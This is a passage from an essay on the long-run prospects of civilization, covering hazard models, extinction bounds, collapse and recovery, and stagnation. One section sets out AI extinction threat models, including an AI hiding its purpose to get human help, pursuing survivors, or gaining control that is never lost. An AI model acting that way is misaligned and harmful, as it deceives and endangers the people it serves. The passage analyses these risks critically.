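Wealth and technology may also give more people access to dangerous tools. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, supposes that E people or groups can end civilization, and that each has the same small probability, P, of doing so in any year. The chance of surviving for y years is then (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P). If a million people had this ability and each had a one in a billion chance per year of using it, on purpose or by accident, the median would be 700 years, and only one civilization in 10²⁴ would last 56,000 years. The visible universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, and Sotos suggests that such short lifetimes could explain why we have found no sign of aliens.

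As a rough guide to how large E might become, he counted people who had published scientific papers on genetic techniques. Nearly 180,000 names appeared on at least five such papers between 2008 and 2015. Few of these people could engineer a deadly virus today, but a few new inventions might enable many of them to do so.

If the number of actors able to end civilization grows, the end comes much sooner. Growth of 1 per cent a year shortens a median survival time of 600 years to about 190. By then there are about seven times as many actors as at the start, and civilization has faced as much total danger as it would have in 600 years with a constant number of actors.

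Since neither E nor P ever falls in Sotos's basic model, the total hazard is infinite and every civilization is doomed. Sotos doubts that even good defences could bring E down to zero and keep it there, because each new kind of attack may need its own defence, which people would have to develop, manufacture and distribute before the attack spread too far. However, he assumes that every attack succeeds and ignores near misses. A failed attack that killed millions might frighten governments into much tighter controls. He also treats settlements on different planets as separate civilizations, since a single attack might not destroy them all.

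In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) assume that each civilization faces a limited number, N, of independent threats early in its history. A civilization that survives them all may spread through its galaxy and become enormous, so the model assumes a time of perils. They don't know what fraction of civilizations survives each threat, so they treat every fraction from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average chance of survival is then 1/2 for each threat and 1/2^N for all of them.

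The next step is to account for the fact that our own civilization is still small. Suppose that a long-lived civilization contains R times as many people as a short-lived one. If long-lived civilizations were common, nearly everyone who ever lived would belong to one that had already grown large. We belong to one that is still small, which is evidence that long-lived civilizations are rare. When R is very large, our chance of becoming one falls to about N!/(ln R)^N, where N is the number of threats a civilization must survive. If R is a million, the chance drops from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent with one threat, and from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent with two.

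This estimate is still far more hopeful than that of the traditional doomsday argument, which applies similar reasoning to humanity alone and would turn an even chance of survival into one in a million. But the adjustment depends on the disputed assumption that we should think of ourselves as randomly chosen from all the people who actually exist. If we should instead consider all the people who might have existed, the adjustment disappears and the chance goes back to 1/2^N. Gerig and colleagues disagree among themselves about which assumption is right.

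### Where the numbers come from

Small changes to invented numbers can alter the results a great deal. In the four-state example, cutting the chance of reaching maturity from 0.08 to 0.04 per century raises the probability of extinction from 0.36 to 0.53. Gerig and colleagues tried two guesses about how many threats a civilization might face. Both gave nearly the same chance of survival at first, but after the adjustment one gave about 2 per cent and the other about 4 in a million. The more pessimistic guess assigned a higher probability to a very large number of threats.

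Expert opinion doesn't settle how high the risk of extinction is. Clancy used the results of a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a good record of short-term predictions, debated the risks to humanity. He estimates that the specialists put the annual risk of extinction 140 times higher than the superforecasters did. Bostrom suggests that published estimates may also be too pessimistic overall, because scholars who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it.

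When estimates differ this much, averaging them can be badly misleading. Suppose the risk of extinction in every century is either 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent, and we think the two are equally likely. The average is about 10 per cent, and a civilization with that risk would have about one chance in 40,000 of lasting a hundred centuries. But our chance of lasting that long would be about 45 per cent, nearly all of it from the possibility that the risk is 0.1 per cent. Uncertainty about the hazard rate is therefore a reason to give a long future more weight than a single best estimate would suggest.

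The historical record does little to narrow the range of plausible hazard rates, since we have observed only one technological civilization and it hasn't ended. Even a risk of 1 per cent a year would have given humanity a 45 per cent chance of surviving the eighty years after 1945. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because every civilization that examines its own past will find that it has survived so far, even if its survival was unlikely. Near misses and smaller disasters are better evidence, because people live to record them.

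Another limitation of Markov chains is that the next state depends only on the current one. *A generalized framework for performance-based earthquake engineering* describes a similar fault in the usual methods for assessing buildings, which implicitly assume that a damaged structure returns to perfect condition at once. Real buildings can accumulate damage, and repairs may take years. The four-state example likewise treats a civilization that has rebuilt five times the same as one that has never collapsed, although the rebuilt one might have used up its best ores or learned to be more careful.

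A Markov chain can account for a past collapse if it has separate states for civilizations that have collapsed and those that have not. If a civilization that has collapsed has a 0.02 chance per century of reaching maturity, instead of 0.08, and the other risks stay the same, then a civilization starting in the present has a 0.52 chance of eventually reaching maturity, rather than 0.64. If a collapse taught people to be more careful, the chance could rise instead. The model can represent either case, but no global industrial civilization has yet collapsed and recovered, so there is no direct evidence for the probabilities.

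## Extinction

Bostrom points out that a species can disappear by changing until its descendants no longer count as the same species, or by dying out and leaving no successor. If people altered their genes or moved their minds into computers until no *Homo sapiens* remained, the species would be extinct even though nobody had died early. Bostrom does not count this as a disaster if the new beings preserve and build on what we value. In discussions of humanity's future, "extinction" usually means that people die out and leave no successor.

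Bostrom observes that the cumulative probability of extinction can never fall over time. Because extinction is permanent, the chance that humanity has died out by 2200 must be at least as high as the chance that it has died out by 2100. The chance that a tyranny rules the world could be lower in 2200 than in 2100, because a tyranny can fall. The permanence of extinction makes it the standard example of an absorbing state.

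Extinction would be permanent for *Homo sapiens* unless aliens, a later species or machines that had outlived us recreated humans, perhaps from stored genomes. This is unlikely, and whoever attempted it would have to raise the first children without human parents.

### Who might come next

Extinction is less clearly permanent for intelligent life in general. MacAskill estimates a better than even chance that another species would replace us if most other mammals survived, and about an even chance that aliens would if no other species did. He infers that preventing human extinction mainly affects who occupies our part of the universe, rather than whether anyone does.

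If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, someone would replace us in 75 per cent of cases, so preventing extinction would raise the chance of the region's being occupied by at most 25 percentage points. MacAskill concludes that if the newcomers' civilizations would be as good as ours on average, preventing extinction might have 75 per cent less long-run value than it first seems. On the same figures, it would have no long-run value if their civilizations were a third better than ours. (None of this counts the deaths of everyone alive at the time, which are reason enough to prevent it.)

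A new species would also have to survive its own dangers. Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, multiplies the chance that intelligent life would evolve again by the chance that it would then avoid extinction. Human extinction would improve the prospects of life on Earth only if this product exceeded humanity's own chance of survival, and Tonn thinks humanity's chance is higher. If a new species had an even chance of surviving its own time of perils, the chance that someone would occupy the region permanently would drop from 75 per cent to about 63.

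A more basic doubt is whether intelligence would evolve again at all. Its evolution on Earth doesn't show that it evolves fairly easily. As Bostrom explained in an interview with the journalist Ross Andersen (2012), anyone who considers the question will be living on a planet that produced intelligent life, however few such planets there are. The same reasoning applies to the most recent part of our own ancestry. MacAskill allows hundreds of millions of years for a second technological species to evolve, and mammals produced the first within 66 million years of the asteroid impact that ended the Cretaceous period. But we would see that timing even if our lineage had been extraordinarily lucky.

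Whether another civilization could arise on Earth after human extinction also depends on what else survives. By Bostrom's dates, complex cells took about 1.8 billion years to evolve from simple ones, and multicellular organisms took another 1.4 billion. At that pace, repeating either step would take longer than the roughly one billion years that Earth should remain habitable. A plague that killed only humans would not require either step to be repeated, whereas a catastrophe that spared only microbes would probably prevent another civilization from evolving here.

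As for aliens, we have seen none. According to Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013), several thinkers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute believed that a civilization could colonize the Milky Way in a million years or less. The economist Robin Hanson infers that some "great filter" prevents lifeless matter from developing into civilizations that fill galaxies. What this implies for our replacements depends on where the filter is:

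- If it is an early step, such as the origin of life, Earth has already passed it. Another mammal might well replace us, but aliens would be rare.
- If it is the step from clever animals to technology, both kinds of replacement are unlikely.
- If it is a danger that destroys nearly all technological species, any newcomers would probably perish too, and humanity's own prospects are poor.

MacAskill's estimate allows for aliens who arrive much later, perhaps from other galaxies, so an apparently empty Milky Way does not refute it. But his two figures are hard to combine because they are not independent. If no species on Earth became intelligent again in hundreds of millions of years, that would suggest that intelligence rarely evolves anywhere, which would make aliens less likely too. If we think it equally likely that both kinds of replacement have a 90 per cent chance and that both have a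 10 per cent chance, each has a 50 per cent chance overall. The chance that nobody comes is then 41 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent it would be if the two were independent. MacAskill's inference still holds on these numbers, but only narrowly.

An AI that killed humanity and then built its own civilization would leave no room for another to arise. In a footnote in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill adds that the AI would plausibly keep aliens out as well.

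### How often nature kills a species like ours

Scientists cannot measure the rate of human extinction directly, because it has never happened. Adding up the risks from asteroids, volcanoes and other known hazards could miss others. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) instead uses how long humanity has survived, which reflects every natural hazard, known or unknown.

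"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" (2019) assumes that natural causes give humanity a constant extinction rate, μ, so that its chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk were 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been only about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower still. Counting from an earlier origin for humanity gives a tighter upper bound on the risk.

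| Starting point | Years survived | Annual risk is probably below | Annual risk is almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the real risk could be far smaller. A risk of 1 in 870,000 per year is about 1 in 8,700 per century. That is far below Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century, but over a billion years it would still make extinction practically certain. To last that long, humanity would need either a much lower natural risk or the technology to reduce it.

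An obvious objection is survivorship bias, since only a species that lasts long enough to develop science can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their result. In one model, a species has the same chance each year of developing science. Even when they made that chance extremely small, the bounds rose by less than a factor of two. If extinction typically came within 1,000 years, nearly all of the few species that developed science would have done so early, and would look back on about 1,000 years of history, not humanity's 200,000.

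The bias becomes severe only if science can almost never develop early. Suppose science always took exactly 200,000 years to develop. Any species able to date its own fossils would then have survived at least that long, so we could not infer the risk from its age. The researchers find such a fixed timetable implausible. They note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. At least some human groups therefore developed much faster than others.

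Other evidence fits the bounds. Hominin species (humans and their extinct relatives) typically lasted about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million. Even on a generous count, mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen about every 17,000 years, but few can have come close to ending the human species. Human communities in South Africa thrived through one of the largest, at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago.

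### Dangers without a track record

The bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or advanced AI, so their survival is not evidence of whether we can survive these. Modern life could also make natural hazards worse. A government might mistake an asteroid strike for a nuclear attack, and travellers can spread a disease that would once have stayed local. The risk researcher Seth Baum similarly argues that the estimate neglects how old threats might interact with the fragile systems of modern civilization (cited in ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, *Extinction of the human species*, 2025).

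Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allow for such effects and use their bound to calculate how large they would have to be. Someone who puts the annual chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous. If the bound is 1 in 870,000, they must believe the increase is at least 870-fold.

They conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, and illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, over four times their loosest bound on natural risk. But the one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptional year. Spread over the eighty years after 1945, a risk of 1 in 3,000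 averages about 1 in 240,000 a year, which exceeds only the tightest bound in the table. Other crises would raise that average. The example shows that nuclear war could pose a greater risk than nature, but doesn't establish that it does.

Opinions about AI vary even more widely. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, gave advanced AI at least a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction or something equally bad. Many leading researchers consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

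### Reaching the last survivors

Most of the disasters that people fear would probably leave some survivors. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report one estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mainly through famine. That would leave around 3 billion alive, and other modellers expect less smoke and milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins found no credible account of how a natural pandemic alone could kill everyone, and they think extinction is more plausible when several disasters combine.

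*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) divides the route to extinction into three stages. A disaster must start, grow to a global scale and then reach everyone. People may prevent the first stage or respond in time to stop the second. If both defences fail, the last one is resilience, the ability of some people to survive a global catastrophe.

A catastrophe could kill almost everyone without causing extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organization RAND, calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. On that estimate, about 99.5 per cent of the survivors would also have to die before recovery was in doubt.

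Survivors would also be harder to reach than those who had died, since they would tend to be the most isolated, the best supplied or the quickest to hide. Bostrom notes that even if a disease killed everyone it infected and 95 per cent of humanity died, groups who quarantined themselves before exposure could save the species. Many threats also weaken as the damage grows. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and armies stop fighting when the states that supply them collapse.

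No refuge protects against everything. *No Place to Hide?*, a survey of research on which regions could best withstand global catastrophes, identifies isolation and food self-sufficiency among the most common advantages. Australia does well against the widest range of threats, but would still depend on continued trade and cooperation. Surviving the initial disaster does not guarantee a future either, since a small group might dwindle over generations after civilization had collapsed.

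Any argument that AI could cause extinction has the same problem. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki break such arguments into steps. An AI-related failure must have serious effects in the real world, spread widely, continue despite attempts to stop it and produce a catastrophe, and then people must fail to survive or recover. Each step needs its own evidence. Evidence that AI could wreck the world's institutions, for example, would not show that it could kill people who had learned to live without them.

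The Sienickis express the probability of extinction through a catastrophe as the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the probability that nobody survives it. If the first were 10 per cent and the second 1 per cent, the result would be 0.1 per cent. They estimate neither probability, and much of the disagreement about AI and extinction is about the second.

Vermeer's team at RAND tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need to aim at extinction, control the necessary physical systems, get human help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed so that it could pursue the survivors.

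The first condition is open to doubt. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe an AI that transforms the Earth's environment for some other purpose, indifferent to whether people survive. Humans have unintentionally destroyed many species this way. Such an AI would not have to hunt for the last survivors if it made the whole planet uninhabitable.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI would not need to act quickly. People would probably not regain control once they had lost it, so the AI could have billions of years to carry out its plans. This is a serious reply, because a refuge that can outlast an epidemic or a few years of darkness might not outlast an opponent that never gives up. But it assumes that the loss of control is permanent, which needs a separate argument.

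## Unrecoverable and recurring collapse

Many civilizations have fallen without their people dying out. Roman's *Theories and Models* cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter, who defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. Bostrom distinguishes local collapses, which ruin one society while others carry on, from global ones, which ruin them all. He also separates global collapses by what follows: people might rebuild for good, never rebuild, or rebuild and collapse again without end. Never rebuilding is a candidate for an absorbing state, and an endless cycle is a candidate for an absorbing set.

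Tainter thinks societies solve their supply problems by becoming more complex, with more officials, armies and infrastructure. Eventually each addition yields less than the one before, and a society that can't scale back may collapse when it can no longer support this complexity. The geographer Jared Diamond puts more weight on environmental damage, such as deforestation, ruined soils and overhunting. He warns that people may tolerate a slow decline when they would have resisted a sudden one.

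Both theories draw on local collapses, the only kind in history. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024) point out in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained* that successors often took over what a fallen society left behind. The Persians reorganized Babylon's administration after conquering the city in 539 BCE, and the Eastern Roman Empire flourished after the Western one fell. Recovery could still be slow where the damage was worst. The city of Rome did not regain its peak population until the 1930s, according to A Happier World, a video channel that has summarized MacAskill's chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future*. After a global collapse, no intact neighbour could take over the ruins, so these recoveries are weak evidence that the world could recover.

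### Could people fail to rebuild?

Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive but could never recover from. Ord is similarly hopeful in *The Precipice*, noting that isolated peoples have founded civilizations independently at least seven times and that survivors would have the remains of our cities to work with. Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on the summary by A Happier World, he says an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely but can't be ruled out. He thinks it matters more which political and ethical systems would dominate the recovered world.

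Civilization might fail to recover because too few people survive. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, estimates that 100 to 1,000 people would have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not once the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, since bad harvests and other shocks could easily wipe out small groups. A larger population would be much safer. If 8 million survivors lived in 800 separate groups, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of losing every group would be about 1 in 3,000.

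This calculation assumes, as Rodriguez acknowledges, that each group's fate is independent of the others'. A lasting change in climate could threaten them all at once. Adding a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that killed every group would make extinction more than 30 times as likely.

Survivors who forgot how to farm would probably learn again if the climate allowed. Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation*, notes that people in several separate regions took up farming at around the same time, after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The leading explanation is that farming needs a stable and temperate climate. When she published the draft, more than two years after writing it, Rodriguez had become more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could last for hundreds of thousands of years and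 could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers.

It is harder to judge whether industry would return, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close to industrializing, which would suggest that a second industrial revolution is likely. Others think Britain had a rare mixture of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention. British methods spread so quickly that no other society had much chance to industrialize independently, and we can't tell from a single case which view is right.

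Survivors would also have less fuel within easy reach than the first industrialists did. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, told 80,000 Hours that we have used up the easily accessible oil but that a lot of coal remains near the surface in places such as China and Russia. One American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, which Rodriguez calculates is twice what all of Britain produced in 1850. A Happier World warns, however, that easily accessible coal is disappearing rapidly, and that survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialize without it.

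Charcoal could replace some of the coal, as it does in Brazilian ironmaking (Lall 2015, *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels*, drawing on an essay by Dartnell). In the same essay, Dartnell concludes that industrializing without any fossil fuels might be possible but would be extremely difficult (discussed in the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*).

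Metals are less of a problem, because using them doesn't destroy them. Dartnell points out that people could smelt the frame of a fallen skyscraper a thousand years from now, since even badly corroded metal is a rich ore. Sulphur would be harder to get. Industry needs it to make acids for fertilizers, batteries and explosives, and miners have already taken most of the easily reached volcanic deposits. Survivors could get it from pyrite, a common mineral, but Rodriguez notes that they would need to know a good deal of chemistry.

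People can lose that kind of knowledge. The inhabitants of one Pacific archipelago forgot how to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Until 1824, builders had mostly lost the art of making concrete, although Roman concrete buildings were still standing. Small populations are especially vulnerable, because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teachers and only a large group is likely to include a few who do better.

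Books are a reason to expect a second attempt at civilization to go better than the first. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war, and books in dry climates could last for centuries. Dartnell is less satisfied with libraries because their books may explain how we make something now, but rarely show someone with no tools how to work up to it step by step.

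Rodriguez estimates that industry would return within 100 to 3,700 years, or within 1,000 to 33,000 years if the first Industrial Revolution was a lucky accident. She assumes that survivors would progress 3 to 90 times as fast as people did the first time. Much of this advantage comes from her guess that useful institutions and values, such as respect for the scientific method, would survive and multiply the pace by 5 to 10. She calls this guess very speculative. Without it, her other assumptions imply a pace between half and nine times the original.

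She puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent. But she gets this figure by comparing the time recovery would take with the natural risk of extinction. This assumes that people would succeed if they lived long enough, which someone who feared an unrecoverable collapse would doubt.

A collapse could also be final even if the conditions preventing recovery were temporary. Suppose that the climate prevented farming for 300,000 years and that the natural risk of extinction was 1 in 870,000 a year, the lowest of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' upper bounds. Humanity would then have about a 29 per cent chance of dying out before it could start to rebuild. A people without industry could not deflect an asteroid or leave the Earth, so if they never recovered they would eventually die out. Unrecoverable collapse is therefore a metastable state that ends in extinction, which is the absorbing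 state.

### Why a cycle would probably end

Bostrom accepts that humanity might rise and fall for many millennia, but his conditions for an endless cycle are hard to meet together. If the cause of collapse depended on luck, such as a badly timed war, some civilization would eventually avoid it. If civilizations had a realistic chance of counteracting the cause, one would eventually succeed and might last. Yet a cause powerful enough to defeat every civilization must also leave enough survivors to start again each time, and they must always rebuild.

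He concludes that an endless cycle would need a carefully balanced mechanism to keep civilization within a fairly narrow band. Nuclear war seems a poor candidate because it would have to destroy industry everywhere, every time, without ever killing everyone or frightening the survivors' descendants into getting rid of the weapons.

The argument works even if the chance of escape is small. If humanity had a 5 per cent chance in each cycle of either dying out or building a civilization that lasted, its chance of still being in the cycle after a hundred collapses would be about 0.6 per cent. The argument can still hold if the chance of escape falls from one cycle to the next. As with the hazard rates of a lasting civilization, the cycle has some chance of continuing for ever only if the chances of leaving it add up to a finite total.

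The chance of building a lasting civilization might fall that fast if each attempt used up more of the Earth's fuel and ores. Rodriguez thinks we might have enough resources to recover once or a few times, but is much less sure that we have enough to recover many times. But the same shortages would make it harder to rebuild at all, so the cycle would eventually end in an unrecoverable collapse.

The chance of extinction would also never fall to zero, because asteroids and volcanoes would be just as dangerous to the hundredth civilization as to the first. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. For the cycle to have an even chance of lasting that long, the natural risk of extinction could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 billion a year, even if nothing else could end the cycle.

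The pattern of collapse and recovery could still last a long time. If each cycle took 5,000 years and had a 0.1 per cent chance of being the last, the pattern would continue for about 5 million years on average.

### Growth as a cause of collapse

In *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening* (2022), Wong and Bartlett propose a cause of collapse that might affect every advanced civilization. They start from research that found that wages, patents, crime and total energy use in cities tend to grow faster than population. These quantities are roughly proportional to the population raised to a power, β, of about 1.2, so doubling a city's population multiplies them by about 2.3.

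In the growth equation that Wong and Bartlett borrow from this research, population and demand for resources become infinite within a finite time if β is above 1. A real city would run short of resources and collapse first, unless an innovation changed the conditions of growth and put off the crisis. Growth would then lead to another crisis in less time, because the time available is proportional to 1/N^(β−1), where N is the population at the start of the new period of growth. With a β of 1.2, a population ten times as large has about 37 per cent less time to find the next innovation.

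Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet may be turning the whole world into one city of this kind. Crises would eventually arrive faster than people could innovate, and missing a single deadline could bring civilization down. They call this "asymptotic burnout". If β is between 1 and 2, a civilization could in theory survive forever by meeting every deadline. If β is above 2, the intervals add up to a finite time, so growth cannot continue beyond a certain date.

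Alternatively, a civilization could see the danger coming and deliberately put stability ahead of growth. To succeed, it must work out how to change course before it burns out. Wong and Bartlett find some encouragement in the ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and in the reduction of the world's nuclear arsenal from over 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. A civilization that fails to change will collapse, and its survivors may build new cities and repeat the process.

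Wong and Bartlett concede that their hypothesis has no direct evidence yet. Jackson and Criado-Perez give reasons to doubt it but don't claim to refute it. They argue that a pattern found in cities need not hold for a whole civilization, and that it varies even among cities. In India, for example, crime grows more slowly than city population, with a β of about 0.87. They also argue that places at an early stage of growth can learn from the crises of those further ahead, and that governments may get better at controlling growth.

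Even if Wong and Bartlett are right, growth would not produce an endless cycle in Bostrom's sense, because each civilization has some chance of choosing to restrain its growth. That chance might improve after each collapse if survivors kept records of what went wrong. Whether a civilization could restrain itself indefinitely is part of the question of permanent stagnation.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

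The April 2026 instalment of *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, by Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis, simulates collapse and recovery in ten worlds that Haqq-Misra's team built earlier. In every active year, a world's level of technology rises by a fixed amount and its stock of resources falls by a fixed amount. The world collapses if the stock runs out or a random shock strikes. It then loses some of its technology and all of its remaining resources, and stays inactive for a set number of years. After that, it regains a fixed share of its original stock and starts growing again.

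| World | Starting stock | Stock used per year | Years inactive after a collapse | Share of original stock regained | Chance of a shock per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 400 | 1.2 | 40 | 15% | 0.3% |
| Wild West | 700 | 1.5 | 70 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Golden Age | 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Living with the Land | 600 | 2.5 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| Transhumanism | 2,500 | 0.1 | 20 | 80% | 0.05% |
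| Sword of Damocles | 1,600 | 1.0 | 50 | 25% | 0.5% |
| Restoration | 400 | 1.5 | 60 | 20% | 0.1% |
| Ouroboros | 800 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0 |
| Deus Ex Machina | 900 | 1.3 | 70 | 35% | 0 |
| Out of Eden | 2,700 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Blanco and colleagues chose these numbers to suit the story of each world and did not base them on historical data. They ran each world 200 times, for a thousand years per run, varying most of the settings slightly but keeping the chance of a shock fixed.

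Golden Age and Out of Eden were active throughout. Transhumanism was active for 99 per cent of the time and avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. The other seven worlds collapsed in every run. Among these, Living with the Land was active for about 38 per cent of the time, Restoration for 57 per cent, Ouroboros for 87 per cent and Deus Ex Machina for 91 per cent.

The researchers then changed one setting at a time in those seven worlds. How fast a world used its resources and what share it regained after a collapse usually made the most difference. The exception was Sword of Damocles, where the chance of a shock mattered most. Near certain thresholds, a small change in the rate of resource use or the share regained could greatly increase the time a world was active. In Ouroboros, rapid depletion and poor recovery produced up to eight collapses, while slow depletion and good recovery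 prevented them.

Much of this follows from simple arithmetic. Living with the Land starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it collapses after 240 years. It is then inactive for 100 years, regains 60 units and uses them up in 24 years. Repeating this pattern for the rest of the thousand years gives 384 active years, almost exactly the simulated result. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because they use up no resources and face no shocks. Their success is an assumption of the model, so it isn't evidence that such societies would be stable.

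The amount of technology that survived a collapse had almost no effect on the results. But in the model's equations, technology affects neither resource use nor recovery, so the simulation can't test whether lost knowledge would prevent people from rebuilding.

In the model, every collapse also ends in recovery, so extinction and permanent dark ages are impossible. Each recovery restores the same share of the original stock, no matter how many collapses came before. If Ouroboros instead regained 35 per cent of the stock it had at the start of the previous cycle, its active periods would shrink from about 615 years to 215, then 75, then 26. They would never total more than about 950 years, however long the simulation ran, and the collapse would eventually become permanent.

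## Permanent stagnation

A civilization could avoid collapse and still stop advancing. Stagnation is a lasting halt well below technological maturity. A mature civilization would also stop inventing, but only because it had nothing important left to invent.

*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* objects that MacAskill applies the word "stagnation" to any society without economic growth, which makes every alternative to growth sound bad. A definition based on technology avoids this problem, because a society can keep inventing after its population and consumption have stopped growing.

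Regions have stagnated before. In his notes to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill describes a marked slowdown in science in the Islamic world that began sometime between 1200 and 1400, though scholars disagree about its timing and extent. Research continued elsewhere, so the slowdown was local, as every past collapse has been.

Bostrom conjectures that humanity will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless research effectively ceases. Even a neglected technology should become easy to develop once instruments and understanding have improved enough. If he is right, a civilization can stagnate permanently only if it effectively stops doing research.

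### Physical law and difficulty

Bostrom considers a permanent plateau at today's level unlikely, because it would mean that humanity reached its final condition during the fastest change in its history. A plateau at a somewhat higher level would be less surprising, but something would have to cause it.

One possible cause of permanent stagnation is that physical law forbids more advanced technology. Bostrom replies that the laws of our universe appear to permit posthuman forms of organization, and he sees no fundamental obstacle to the technology needed to build them. In any case, a civilization that had reached the limits of physics would be technologically mature by definition, even if those limits were low.

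Another possible reason for permanent stagnation is that the next steps are too hard. Bostrom answers that if the difficulty is only a long series of feasible steps, progress will take a long time but will not stop. For the barrier to be permanent, every route forward would have to depend on enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts.

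Some writers have described similar barriers. In *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because each safety mechanism adds complexity and so creates new ways for things to go wrong. Hiring more guards, for example, raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. Jaron Lanier made a similar argument about software. Bostrom finds these arguments problematic, and points out that permanent stagnation would require barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and any other route to posthumanity.

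Research can also get steadily harder without ever becoming impossible. MacAskill estimates that each doubling of the level of technology takes about four times as much research effort as the one before. If effort stayed constant and one doubling took 10 years, the next four would take 40, 160, 640 and 2,560 years, according to a video on stagnation by A Happier World. If the series continued, technology would double only 14 times in about 900 million years. People living through the later doublings could hardly tell such progress from a halt, but technology would still end up about 16,000 times as advanced by this measure.

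### A shrinking population

Research effort might not stay constant. In *The End of Economic Growth* (2022), the economist Charles Jones asks what would happen if the world's population shrank indefinitely. A stable population needs slightly more than two births per woman, but the average in high-income countries was about 1.7 in the figures he used.

In his simplest model, everyone has some chance of coming up with new ideas, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. If the population shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the growth rate shrinks by the same percentage. These shrinking growth rates have a finite sum, so knowledge approaches a ceiling. Average income levels off at e^(g/η) times its starting level, where g is the initial growth rate of income and η is the rate at which the population declines. If both are 1 per cent a year, people eventually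 become about 2.7 times as rich as they were at the start.

In a second version, ideas get harder to find. Knowledge, A, grows at a rate proportional to N^λ × A^(−β), where N is the population, λ measures how much extra people add to research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ and β are taken from studies of research productivity and the 1 per cent rates stay the same, income ends up only 60 to 90 per cent higher than at the start.

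Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because the population keeps shrinking towards zero while living standards level off. Eight billion people declining by 1 per cent a year would number roughly 350,000 after a thousand years. Taken literally, the model describes slow extinction, with temporary stagnation along the way. If the population instead settled at a low but constant level, people would keep having ideas, and living standards would rise without limit, though ever more slowly.

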